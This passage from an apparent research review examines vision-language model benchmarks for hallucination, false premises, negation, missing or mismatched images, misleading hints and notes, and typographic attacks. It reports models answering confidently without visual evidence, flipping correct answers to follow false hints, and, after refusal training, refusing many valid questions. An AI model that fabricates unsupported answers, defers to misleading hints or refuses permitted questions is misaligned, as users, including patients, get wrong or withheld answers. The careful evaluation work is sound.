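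- **Random:** any three kinds that the annotators did not find in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the three missing kinds that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the three missing kinds that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. If there is a dining table, one of them might be a fork.

(No model takes part in the choice, so these are not adversarial items in the sense used for AdVQA.)

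The table gives accuracy in percent for InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half the questions are about absent objects.

| Choice of absent objects | All questions | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.73 | 93.93 | 83.5 |
| Popular | 81.37 | 93.93 | 68.8 |
| Adversarial | 74.37 | 93.33 | 55.4 |

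The questions about present objects are the same each time, so the drop comes from the questions about absent ones. An absent object chosen at random is often out of place, like a giraffe in a kitchen, and a model can reject it from the general look of the scene. But a fork would fit in a scene with a plate, so the model has to look for it. When four of the models described photographs with a dining table, 56–66% of the objects they made up were among the ten kinds that most often appear with one. Some of those kinds are probably common in other scenes too, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of popularity.

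Three of the five models answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions. POPE's main score, F1, penalizes this only lightly. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of "yes" answers that are correct and R is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers with "yes". A model that always answers "yes" has P = 50% and R = 100%, so its F1 is 67%, while a model that always answers "no" scores zero.

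### How wrong labels changed the POPE ranking

For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle, for example, and parsley for broccoli. The "no" labels were better, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Here, annotators had typically missed something small or hidden, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw.

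Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. The table shows three of them, with scores averaged over the three versions of POPE.

| Model | "Yes" answers, original test (%) | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
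| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |

Most of the labeling errors were objects wrongly listed as present, so the original test rewarded models for saying "yes" too often. InternVL2.5-78B missed 254 objects according to the original labels, but about 78 according to the corrected ones. The models' scores are close together, so small corrections can move a model many places in the ranking.

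Wrong labels explain little of why the adversarial questions are harder than questions about random objects. About 9.5% of the "no" labels on adversarial questions were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 1.6% for random objects. That is a difference of about 8 points, while InstructBLIP's accuracy on absent objects was 28 points lower on the adversarial questions.

Label errors matter more for newer systems because these systems make fewer real errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the picture. On POPE, 234 of these answers were wrong by the original labels. By the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and another 41 were dropped as ambiguous, so fewer than a quarter were real errors. This is the effect calculated for AdVQA, and it is probably stronger here because the system presumably stops after one look only when it is confident.

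### False premises and plausible false statements

The question "What colour is the dog's collar?" assumes that there is a dog, whereas "Is there a dog?" allows the answer "no". A model built to be helpful may name a colour even when the picture has no dog. *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (2024) introduced MAD-Bench, which consists of 1,000 pictures with deceptive prompts in five categories: prompts that give the wrong number of objects, mention an object that isn't there, misdescribe an object, misdescribe the scene or misinterpret text in the picture.

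Prompts about missing objects make up 778 of the 1,000 items, so an overall score mostly reflects that category. The prompts in all five categories are deceptive, so a model that disputed every premise would do well. Pairing each false premise with a true one would identify such a model.

*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a match, but its items are statements to judge, not questions with a hidden assumption. Its benchmark, M²CQA, has 9,990 photographs from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each photograph comes with one true statement and two false but plausible ones, and the model judges every statement separately. For one photograph, the true statement is that the weapon is a traditional khanjar, and the false ones are that it is a ceremonial sword and that it is a hunting knife. The statements exist in English, Modern Standard Arabic,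 and the Egyptian and Levantine dialects.

Questions that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both answered correctly without the picture were discarded, to keep out those that a model could answer from the text.

Their measure, the counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR), includes only photographs for which the model accepted the true statement:

CFHR = (Acc(true) − Acc(all three)) / Acc(true)

If a model accepts the true statement for 90 of 100 photographs and also rejects both false ones for 60 of those 90, its CFHR is 30/90, or 33%. The CFHR leaves out cases the model got wrong from the start, as does the flip rate used when a false hint follows a correct answer. A model that always says "true" has a CFHR of 100%, and one that guesses at random has a CFHR of 75%, because it rejects both false statements a quarter of the time.

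AIN, a model designed for Arabic, accepted 97% of the true statements in dialectal Arabic, but its CFHR was 79%, slightly worse than random guessing. Gemma-3-27B had a CFHR of 30% in Modern Standard Arabic despite an F1 score of 86%. Fanar, another Arabic model, had a lower CFHR than AIN partly because it rejected more of both the true and false statements. A low CFHR therefore means little unless the model also accepts most of the true statements.

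CFHR rose from English to Modern Standard Arabic and was higher still in the dialects. Some of this increase could come from the machine translations. The labels are also uncertain. Two people who judged a sample of the statements disagreed on about 22% of them, often over fine cultural distinctions, so a model with a CFHR of 20 or 30% may be better than its score indicates.

Mousi and colleagues also compared three prompts. The first requested only "true" or "false", the second requested an answer followed by a justification, and the third requested reasoning before the answer. Reasoning first often raised CFHR, especially in Arabic, though the abstract says it did so "consistently". A model takes its own earlier text as input, so a weak argument can affect its answer. For example, a model asked whether a lantern and warm lights represent Christmas Eve might list everything in the picture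 that suits Christmas and answer "true" on that basis. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of prompts can't confirm it.

Asking models to answer first and justify afterwards generally lowered CFHR. The justification itself can't have helped, because the model wrote it after answering. The request for evidence must have made the model more careful, or perhaps just more willing to say "false". The test used Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models trained to reason. On MVI-Bench, reasoning before answering helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a lot.

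### Negated questions

A negated question can be answered, but a model that overlooks the word "not" will give the opposite answer. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to negate questions from 20 existing datasets, which cover everyday photographs (including VQA v2), documents and charts, text in pictures, and subjects such as mathematics and science. For example, "Who wrote this book?" becomes "Who did not write this book?" The benchmark keeps the original right answer and one wrong answer, and swaps which one counts as correct.

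GPT-4o judged that 7,379 of 9,018 questions could be negated, which excluded questions such as "Find the value of x". In a check of 100 negated questions, 97 were correct.

Qwen2-VL-72B, the best of 20 models, scored 92.2% on the original two-option questions and 72.7% on the negated ones. The average drop across models was 29.7 points. The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions and got 89 right. Of their 11 errors, nine were on questions that needed specialist knowledge and two came from faulty conversions.

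In some model families, medium-sized models did worse on negated questions than small ones, and only the largest improved again. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a combination of two skills, which a simple formula can illustrate. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the original questions, and *n* the share of negated questions in which it takes the "not" into account. When it overlooks the "not", it is right only if it would have got the original question wrong. If the two skills are independent, its accuracy on negated questions is

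n · a + (1 − n)(1 − a).

A small model with a = 60% and n = 20% would score 44%. A larger model with a = 85% and n = 30% would be better at both skills but score only 36%. By the same formula, Qwen2-VL-72B took the "not" into account about 77% of the time.

The models had probably seen few negations in training. Only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not", and captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture. All 20 models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may do better. The questions are somewhat artificial, because people seldom ask who did not write a book. But someone with a nut allergy might well ask which dish on a menu has no nuts, and it would be dangerous for a model to overlook the "no".

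### Answers without visual evidence

Testers can also make a question unanswerable by removing the evidence from the image. Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *KOALA*, used one program to outline the object a question is about and another to erase it and fill in the background. In one example, they removed a bat from a child's hands and asked what the child was holding. None of the models, which included GPT-4o-mini, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, recognised more than 30% of such questions as unanswerable.

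A response counted as correct only if it stated that information was missing or asked for more. Answering that the child was holding nothing would apparently have been marked wrong, though it seems a perfectly good answer. GPT-4o-mini made up answers more often when the rest of the picture contained many clues to the missing object, as POPE's results on co-occurring objects would suggest.

Asking about a picture without supplying one avoids disputes about what the picture shows. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 such questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They counted how often a model described the missing picture without any sign of doubt, which they named "mirage reasoning". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions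 of the kind that benchmarks commonly add, most did it 90–100% of the time.

When Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times to diagnose each of several kinds of medical image without being given one, it reported more diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, than normal findings. If a photograph of a mole failed to upload, the user could get a frightening diagnosis and no sign that the image was missing.

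Asadi and colleagues then ran four leading models on six standard benchmarks without the pictures or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, but this figure includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored about 48% without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-5.1 therefore kept about 45% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

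A small language model was trained on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark, without any images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over ten points more than the average radiologist. The question-only models of 2015 had also answered questions about images without seeing them.

When the image was left out, GPT-5.1 did better if it wasn't told that the image was missing than if it was told so and asked to guess. A filter meant to remove questions that models can answer without the image may therefore let too many of them through if the models are told to guess.

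To clean a benchmark, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of the questions. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, accuracy with images fell from 62–69% to 15–23%, about what guessing among five options would give. This drop doesn't show that the models can't use images, because the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck and could have answered from the image, and it keeps questions with wrong labels or misleading wording. AdVQA's selection of failures had the same problem.

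Models can also answer without using the picture when they do have one, which is harder to detect. *Mirage Probes* (2026) identifies such responses by comparing a model's answers with and without the picture. It treats the result as only a proxy, because the answers could match either because the model ignored the picture or because the question was easy to answer both ways.

### Blank images, easy mismatches and hard ones

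Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested each question with the right picture, a black picture, a wrong picture from a different domain and a wrong picture from the same domain. If the question is about a chest X-ray, a street scene is easy to spot as a mismatch, but another patient's X-ray is hard.

The mirage rate is the share of all inputs that have no valid picture but that the model answers anyway. Three quarters of the inputs have no valid picture, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Without special instructions, the 14 models had rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. Dividing a model's rate by 0.75 gives the share of invalid inputs it answered, which is about 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 (mirage rate 57.3%) and about 97% for GPT-5.4 (72.6%).

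When the prompt told the models to classify the picture as well as answer, the shares fell to about 15% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 24% for GPT-5.4. These two could often tell when asked, so much of their problem is that they don't check by default. Some weaker models couldn't do the check at all, including BLIP2, which still accepted every picture.

Hard mismatches are difficult for automatic detectors too. Miah and colleagues built one that compares the question with small patches of the picture. Given a right and a wrong picture, it scores the right one higher about 90% of the time when the wrong picture comes from another domain, but only 74% of the time when both come from the same domain. On one set of chest X-rays, the main part of the detector did no better than chance. Mismatched X-rays are also the most worrying case in practice, because a doctor who gets a fluent report on the wrong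 patient's X-ray may have no reason to doubt it.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that models answer without evidence because of how developers train them. Standard training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer. Compare the best possible model that uses the picture with the best possible one that ignores it. The second model's loss is higher by exactly

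I(A; V | Q),

the amount of information that the picture V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. When questions are easy to guess, this is close to zero, so training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the picture. Ordinary training data also never include a question with a missing or wrong picture, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

Their experiments support the second point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 44.7% of invalid inputs as if the picture were valid. After further training only on questions with the right pictures, it did so 96.4% of the time. Training that also included blank and wrong pictures, with a refusal as the target, lowered the rate to 6.1%. The rate was 73.9% with data that teach a model to reject false premises about a valid picture, such as a question about a dog that isn't there, so this training evidently does little to help a model notice that it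 has the wrong picture.

The measured rate of mirages depends on the judge. Ahmed and colleagues' main judge, another AI model, is told what the picture showed and doesn't count an answer as a mirage if it describes the picture correctly. A judge that reads only the text, like the one Asadi and colleagues used, gave higher rates for untrained models (70–98% compared with 45–88%). Both judges found more mirages than human labelers did, so the published rates are probably too high.

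### The cost of refusing more often

A model can avoid every unsupported answer by refusing all questions. In the study by Miah and colleagues, Phi-3.5-Vision had one of the lowest mirage rates when it had to classify the pictures, because it called nearly all of them unrelated. Carragher and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included pairs of contradictory pictures, for which the right response was to say that the question had no clear answer. Afterwards, the models gave this response to most questions with two pictures, even when the pictures agreed.

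The table shows the trade-off in Ahmed and colleagues' results. Both columns are percentages, and lower is better. The InternVL3-8B rows come from the final test and the Qwen2.5-VL-7B rows from a development set.

| Model | Answers with a blank or wrong picture | Refuses with the right picture |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, first training run | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| InternVL3-8B, second training run | 2.9 | 44.3 |
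| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 44.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, told to decline if unsure of the evidence | 7.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judges the picture first | 0.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one training run | 6.0 | 29.2 |

The two InternVL3-8B runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. The second run did much better on the measure in the first column, but it answered only 35.9% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 49.6% for the first run and 52.9% for the untrained model.

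Which run is better depends on how often the picture is missing or wrong. That is true of three quarters of the test inputs, but suppose that in ordinary use it is true of ten questions in 1,000. The first run would answer about one of those ten and wrongly refuse about 61 of the other 990. The second would answer almost none of the ten but refuse about 439 of the valid questions. Preventing one unsupported answer would therefore mean refusing nearly 380 more valid questions. A hospital might accept some of those extra refusals, but most users would stop using the model.

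Developers can adjust this balance after training. Ahmed and colleagues made the Qwen model in the last row less likely to begin a refusal, which reduced its wrong refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its unsupported answers from 6.0% to 10.3%. They also compared this run with another, and found that the two runs' rates of unsupported answers differed by 8.1 points without adjustment, but by at most 2.7 points when both refused valid questions equally often. Most of the gap came from how readily each run refused, and only a little from how well it could tell a right picture from a wrong one.

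## False hints and notes beside an unchanged image

A user may send a model a picture with a guess about what it shows, and hospital software may attach last month's report to an X-ray. Some of that text will be wrong. The error is in the added text, not in the question as with a false premise, so the model can answer by looking at the picture and ignoring that text.

### How one hint changes correct answers

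Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether the bus in a photograph is blue. Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024) recorded answers like this in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, then asked each question again with a hint such as "The true answer is No." Their "misleading rate" is the flip rate. The second prompt doesn't include the model's first answer, so the model has no record of answering correctly.

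Across nine standard datasets and twelve open models, one false hint overturned 65.39% of the correct answers on average. The rate ranged from about 46% for GLM4V-9B to 92% for CogVLM. CogVLM's figure is doubtful because the paper gives both 94% and 25% on the same dataset, but the average without CogVLM is still 63%. When the hint named the right answer instead, 83.35% of the initially wrong answers became right.

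Dang and colleagues then built the Multimodal Uncertainty Benchmark (MUB) from about 2,500 questions on which hints had swayed at least six of the twelve models. Hints had swayed six models on questions in the "low" group, nine in the "medium" group and all twelve in the "high" group. The high flip rates are therefore partly a result of how the questions were selected, much as selecting questions that models had failed lowered accuracy on AdVQA. The average misleading rate of above 86% given in the abstract fits only the high group. In the low group, hints that named a wrong answer flipped 45.85% of correct answers.

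The five closed models played no part in choosing the questions. The table shows their flip rates in percent.

| Model | Hint names a wrong answer, low → high group | Hint only implies it, low → high group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4 → 77.6 | 46.5 → 78.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 34.9 → 72.5 | 60.2 → 78.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-max | 28.6 → 64.1 | 71.8 → 84.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47.8 → 91.9 | 86.6 → 95.5 |
| GLM-4V | 62.2 → 82.8 | 73.4 → 81.8 |

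GPT-4o wrote the implied hints. One hint for the blue bus is that blue buses are quite rare in urban areas, which may be true but is irrelevant to the bus in the picture.

In the low group, implied hints look much more effective than hints that name a wrong answer, but the comparison may not be fair. In the high group, the published rates for nearly all the open models match those from an experiment that used five implied hints per question. With one hint, the average was 66% instead of 88%. In other experiments on the low group that used equal numbers of hints, one hint that named a wrong answer flipped about 47% of correct answers, and one implied hint flipped about 53%. With five hints, the rates were 72% and 76%. Implied hints therefore seem only slightly more misleading.

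The flip rate depended more on the model than on the wording of the hint. Across eleven wordings tested on the low group, the average flip rate ranged from about 39% for "the user's answer is" to 57% for "While it might seem otherwise, the correct answer is". InternVL-Chat-V1-5 stayed below 11% with every wording, while Yi-VL-6B stayed at 80% or above.

One of the control experiments makes all these rates harder to interpret. Dang and colleagues added a single wrong character or word to each question, with no hint, and 62% of the correct answers became wrong. If a typo flips nearly as many correct answers as a false hint does, many of the flips may come from unstable answers instead of trust in the hint, though the paper presents the result as further evidence of vulnerability. Some answers were certainly unstable. When four models answered questions from the high group 20 times each, the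 most common answer made up less than about 62% of the responses for roughly half of the questions.

A model may change its answer because of what the hint says or just because text was added. A tester can separate these causes by checking whether the new answer matches the hint and whether harmless text changes as many answers.

### Learning to ignore hints

Warnings had little effect: the average flip rate was still 74% when Dang and colleagues labelled the added text as misleading and told the models to ignore it. They then fine-tuned the twelve open models on 2,000 other questions with hints. Half of the hints named an answer and the other half implied one.

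The table shows the results for the medium group. The figures are averages in percent, calculated from the results for each model.

| Hint | What the rate counts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer | Right answers that became wrong | 71 | 9 |
| Names the right answer | Wrong answers that became right | 78 | 8 |
| Implies a wrong answer | Right answers that became wrong | 83 | 38 |
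| Implies the right answer | Wrong answers that became right | 82 | 61 |

The drop from 71% to 9% is less of a success than it looks, because helpful changes also fell, from 78% to 8%. Dang and colleagues describe both drops as greater resistance to misleading information, but rejecting a correct hint isn't resistance to misinformation. The model seems to have learned to disregard any sentence that names an answer.

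Subtracting the rate of harmful changes from the rate of helpful ones shows how selective a model is. A model that follows every hint scores 0, and so does one that ignores them all. For hints that name an answer, the difference was 7 points before training and −1 afterwards. For implied hints, it rose from −1 to 23, so the models became more selective there. Part of that gain may have come about because some of the helpful hints GPT-4o wrote contained the answer. In a separate test on nine untrained models, masking the answer in the hints lowered the rate of helpful changes from 84% to 64%.

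The training improved accuracy on ordinary questions without hints by about five points on MUB and by one or two points on two other datasets.

### Chest X-rays with a misleading note

Radiologists read an X-ray together with the reason for ordering it and the patient's earlier reports, so a medical model that ignored all this text would lose useful information. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests whether models can keep a correct answer both when the text is right and when it is wrong.

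The test uses 240 chest X-rays from a public hospital collection. For each one, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and chose a plausible but false alternative. The model has to pick one of 12 labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". It first sees the X-ray alone, then again with one addition at a time, for 2,522 test items in total.

The text additions are the reason for the X-ray, the report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note on the current one. The radiologist rewrote each text to point to the false finding but kept details such as the location and severity. The visual additions are an earlier X-ray and an arrow. In the misleading version, the earlier X-ray belongs to another patient who has the false finding, and the arrow points away from the real finding.

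Lee and colleagues tested five general open models, two open medical models, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives averages in percent. The first two columns of figures are flip rates, and the last is the share of flips in the misleading condition where the new answer was the false finding.

| Addition | Reliable version | Misleading version | Flips to the false finding |
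|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Earlier report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Reason for the X-ray | 31.3 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2 | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Arrow | 42.4 | 61.7 | 16.5 |

Even reliable additions changed many correct answers. Another patient's X-ray caused only 6.5 points more flips than an earlier X-ray of the same patient, so most of those flips probably had little to do with the misleading content. For preliminary notes, the false and reliable versions differed by almost 65 points.

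A misplaced arrow flipped about as many answers as a false report, so false text did not always change more answers than misleading images did. The two differed more clearly in which answers the models switched to. Across all models, 74.6% of the flips caused by false text were to the false finding, compared with 17.6% of those caused by misleading images. Picking at random among the eleven wrong labels would give about 9%.

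The comparison favours text, though, because a false note names a disease while a misplaced arrow only marks a spot. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their visual cues may have pointed less specifically to the false finding. Labelling the arrow with the name of the disease would be fairer, but it would add text to the visual cue.

The models were also poor at reading the X-rays. Without additions, their accuracy ranged from 8.3%, the rate expected from guessing among 12 labels, to 35.8%. The weakest model's flip rates are based on 20 correct answers, many of which were probably lucky guesses. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison using only models with at least 20% accuracy, and the gap between text and images barely changed.

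| Model | X-ray alone (%) | With a reliable note (%) | With a false note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B (medical) | 35.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 31.7 | 64.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 70.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 68.8 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2 | 66.2 | 11.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that medical training doesn't protect models against false notes, because the two medical models lost the most percentage points on average. But those two models also started with higher accuracy, and they kept about half of it, compared with about 40% for the closed models and 30% for the general open ones.

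These results come from prompts that required a single-letter answer, with no "unsure" option and minimal reasoning. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.5, Lee and colleagues told the model to prefer the image whenever the text disagreed with it. The flip rate fell from 76.7% to 41.1% for false notes and from 54.8% to 37.0% for false reports. Only calling the image the primary evidence made no clear difference. The team didn't repeat the test with reliable notes, so the model may have become better at telling false notes from reliable ones, or it may have stopped using notes, as the fine-tuned models on MUB did with hints that named an answer.

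### Text and pictures that only distract

Added text can also be irrelevant to the question. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues added distractions to school science questions. In one example, the statement "The Earth is actually flat" precedes a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. GPT-3.5 wrote the distracting text, and an image generator made the distracting pictures.

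The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first three models reason before they answer.

| Model | Text added to a question without a hint | Text added to a useful hint | Picture added to a question without one | Second picture added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −0.40 | −1.90 | +0.60 | +1.04 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | −5.75 | −1.25 | +0.30 | +6.15 |
| MM-EUREKA-7B | −6.65 | −1.65 | −1.05 | +6.62 |
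| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −6.95 | −3.05 | −2.30 | +6.60 |
| GPT-4o | −2.00 | −1.95 | −0.50 | −2.14 |

(The paper's text calls the first model "GPT-o4 mini" and its results table "GPT-4o mini". The text lists it among the reasoning models, so o4-mini is the likelier reading.)

The two small models that reason before answering lost nearly as much accuracy from a distracting hint as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary model of the same size, so reasoning first gave them little protection. o4-mini hardly lost any, but it also answered about 97% of the questions correctly without the distraction. The gains of more than six points from an irrelevant second picture are hard to explain, and suggest that something else changed between the two conditions, such as how the models handled the input.

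Liu and colleagues conclude that distracting text generally does more harm than distracting pictures. That holds for most models on the science questions, but not on a second test built from real-world photographs. In that test, added text lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 67.19% to 62.09%, while an unrelated picture lowered it to 56.99%. The picture also did more harm than the text for LLaVA, and GPT-4o lost about three points with either distraction.

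All these losses are much smaller than the effects of false hints in MUB. A closer look at VL-Rethinker's answers showed that adding a distracting hint made about 3% of the correct ones wrong. Contradictory and misleading hints did the most damage and non sequiturs did none, so irrelevant text is apparently much easier to disregard than text that recommends an answer.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant information had mixed results. It raised the smallest Qwen2-VL model's score from 63.30% to 73.80% on questions with an added picture, but slightly lowered a larger one's. Fine-tuning on questions with distracting pictures helped both models that Liu and colleagues trained. They don't report how the trained models did on clean questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with school science.

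### Misleading words inside the scene

The wrong text can also be in the photograph itself. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs that each show an object next to a handwritten word for something else, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Each photograph has a copy with the word covered up. The model must say whether the picture shows the object or the thing the word names. The table gives accuracy in percent.

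| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |

The three LLaVA models use the same image encoder. When that encoder was used alone to match pictures with labels, it got only 33.9% right with the word visible. The 34B model got 84.9% right, so the encoder's output must still contain a good deal of information about the object, and the larger language model makes better use of it. Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with size, however, since the 7B and 13B versions did equally badly.

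Dang and colleagues also put their hint in the picture, as a watermark reading "The true answer is" followed by a wrong option. The watermark flipped 55% of the open models' correct answers on MUB's low group, compared with 47% when the same words were in the prompt. A filter that checks only the user's text would miss such a hint.

### When the note deserves to be believed

A high flip rate can be consistent with good judgment, because the model isn't told which of its answers are right and a note may come from someone who knows more. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers correctly from the image alone, and *r* the probability that the note is right. If their errors are independent, the note is right and the model wrong with probability r(1 − p), and the reverse happens with probability p(1 − r). The first probability is larger whenever r is larger than p, so the model should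 follow whichever source is more reliable.

If a model reads 30% of X-rays correctly and is given notes that are right 80% of the time, only the note is right in 56% of cases and only the model in 6%. When exactly one is right, it is the note about nine times in ten, so the model should usually follow the note. Doing so would still earn a very poor flip rate, because that metric counts only the cases in which the model was right to begin with.

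GPT-5.5's accuracy on MC-CXR was 30.4% with the X-ray alone, 70.8% with a reliable note and 10.8% with a false one. If a share *h* of the notes is reliable, its expected accuracy is 10.8 + 60*h* percent, which exceeds 30.4% once *h* is above about a third. A hospital whose notes were reliable more often than that would get more accurate answers from this model by including them, even though false notes overturn most of its correct answers.

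The argument doesn't justify the failures on SCAM. LLaVA-1.6 13B recognised 98.9% of the objects when the word was covered, so by the same rule it should follow the word only if such words are right more than 98.9% of the time. MUB falls in between. The models got about 62% of its questions right without hints, and someone who writes "The true answer is No" might well be right more often than that. A model could also take such a sentence as an instruction about what to answer rather than as evidence.

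How much a model should rely on the note also depends on what the note is about. A picture can show whether a bus is blue, but not whether a patient has had a fever for three days. The text is the only source for the fever, and a model that always trusted the image over the text would ignore it.

A fair test therefore has to include both true and false notes, and count how often true notes correct wrong answers as well as how often false notes make right answers wrong. It also needs a harmless addition, such as an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to show how many answers would have changed anyway. MUB and MC-CXR each have some of these parts. MUB measures helpful changes, but treats it as an improvement when they disappear after training. MC-CXR pairs reliable notes with misleading ones, but its flip rates leave out the wrong answers that a reliable note corrects, which are reflected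 only in the overall accuracies.

Testers should also vary how reliable the notes are and tell the model where they come from. A model should give more weight to a signed report than to an automatic draft, and should need stronger evidence to change its answer when the image is clear. Hint wording made little difference in MUB, which suggests that its open models mostly didn't weigh hints by their source. "The user's answer is" flipped fewer correct answers than "the correct answer is", but only by about six points.

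### From test items to systems in use

These tests predict that a deployed model will often repeat an error in the text it receives, but they don't show how often it will receive one. Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 X-rays through a model that reads 80% of them correctly, and 1% of the attached draft notes name the wrong finding. Without the notes, the model would have read 80 of the 100 X-rays with false notes correctly. At MC-CXR's average flip rate for false notes, it would now get about 62 of those 80 wrong. This is a rough guess, since a more accurate model might well be misled less often. Correct notes could also fix many of the roughly 2,000 mistakes the model would make without them, so overall accuracy could still rise.

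About 53 of the 62 new errors would repeat the finding in the note. A doctor might then take the model's agreement with the draft as confirmation, although the model had only copied the draft. To prevent this, the software could record the model's answers before and after the model sees the note, and show the doctor both when they differ.

Dang and colleagues concede that everyday users are less likely to mislead a model deliberately, but false notes can also be accidental. Lee and colleagues mention reports that are out of date, belong to another patient or contain a mistake in an automatic summary. Neither study measures how often such text reaches a system in use, and Lee and colleagues warn against calling any model clinically safe or unsafe based on their benchmark alone. Field evidence would require records of real cases, with the model's answers before and after it received the note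 and a later diagnosis to show which answer was right.

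## Why structured negative examples are scarce, and what happens when they are made

Suppose an editor removes the cat from a photograph of a cat on a sofa and changes nothing else. The tester knows that the correct answer to "Is there a cat on the sofa?" is now "no". This is a structured negative example. If the editor had changed several things, the tester couldn't trace an error to its cause. The original photograph serves as a matched positive, without which a model that always says "no" would look good. The pair is also labelled "object removed", so the tester can see that a model copes with missing objects but not, say, with wrong colours.

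Many negative examples have only some of these properties. POPE's questions about absent objects have known answers but no matched positives, because its questions about present objects are about different objects. The sets that come closest to all four properties, such as CDH-Bench and MVI-Bench, have only a few hundred pairs each.

### People seldom write down what is missing

Vision-language models learn largely from pictures with captions, and captions rarely mention what a picture doesn't show. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute this to reporting bias, the habit of leaving out whatever seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone captioning a photo of a dog and a cat has no reason to mention that there are no parrots, unless somebody has asked. Captions often leave out exact numbers too, because "a group of cats" is usually enough.

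To measure this, they searched four collections for words that signal negation or counting. They then read 100 matches of each kind per collection to estimate how many described something visible in the picture. The table gives percentages of all the texts in each collection.

| Collection | Negation words | Real negation (estimate) | Counting words | Real counting (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
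| LAION-2B, captions from the web | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| COCO, captions by paid workers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Training data of Molmo | 6.0 | 3.2 | 28.8 | 16.8 |

These are rough estimates. The LAION figure for negation is based on at most 20 real cases among the 100 matches. Negation is also rare only in relative terms, since 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions. "Black" is also easier to learn, because black shoes and a black horse share a visible colour, while a picture with no dog and a picture with no hat may have nothing in common.

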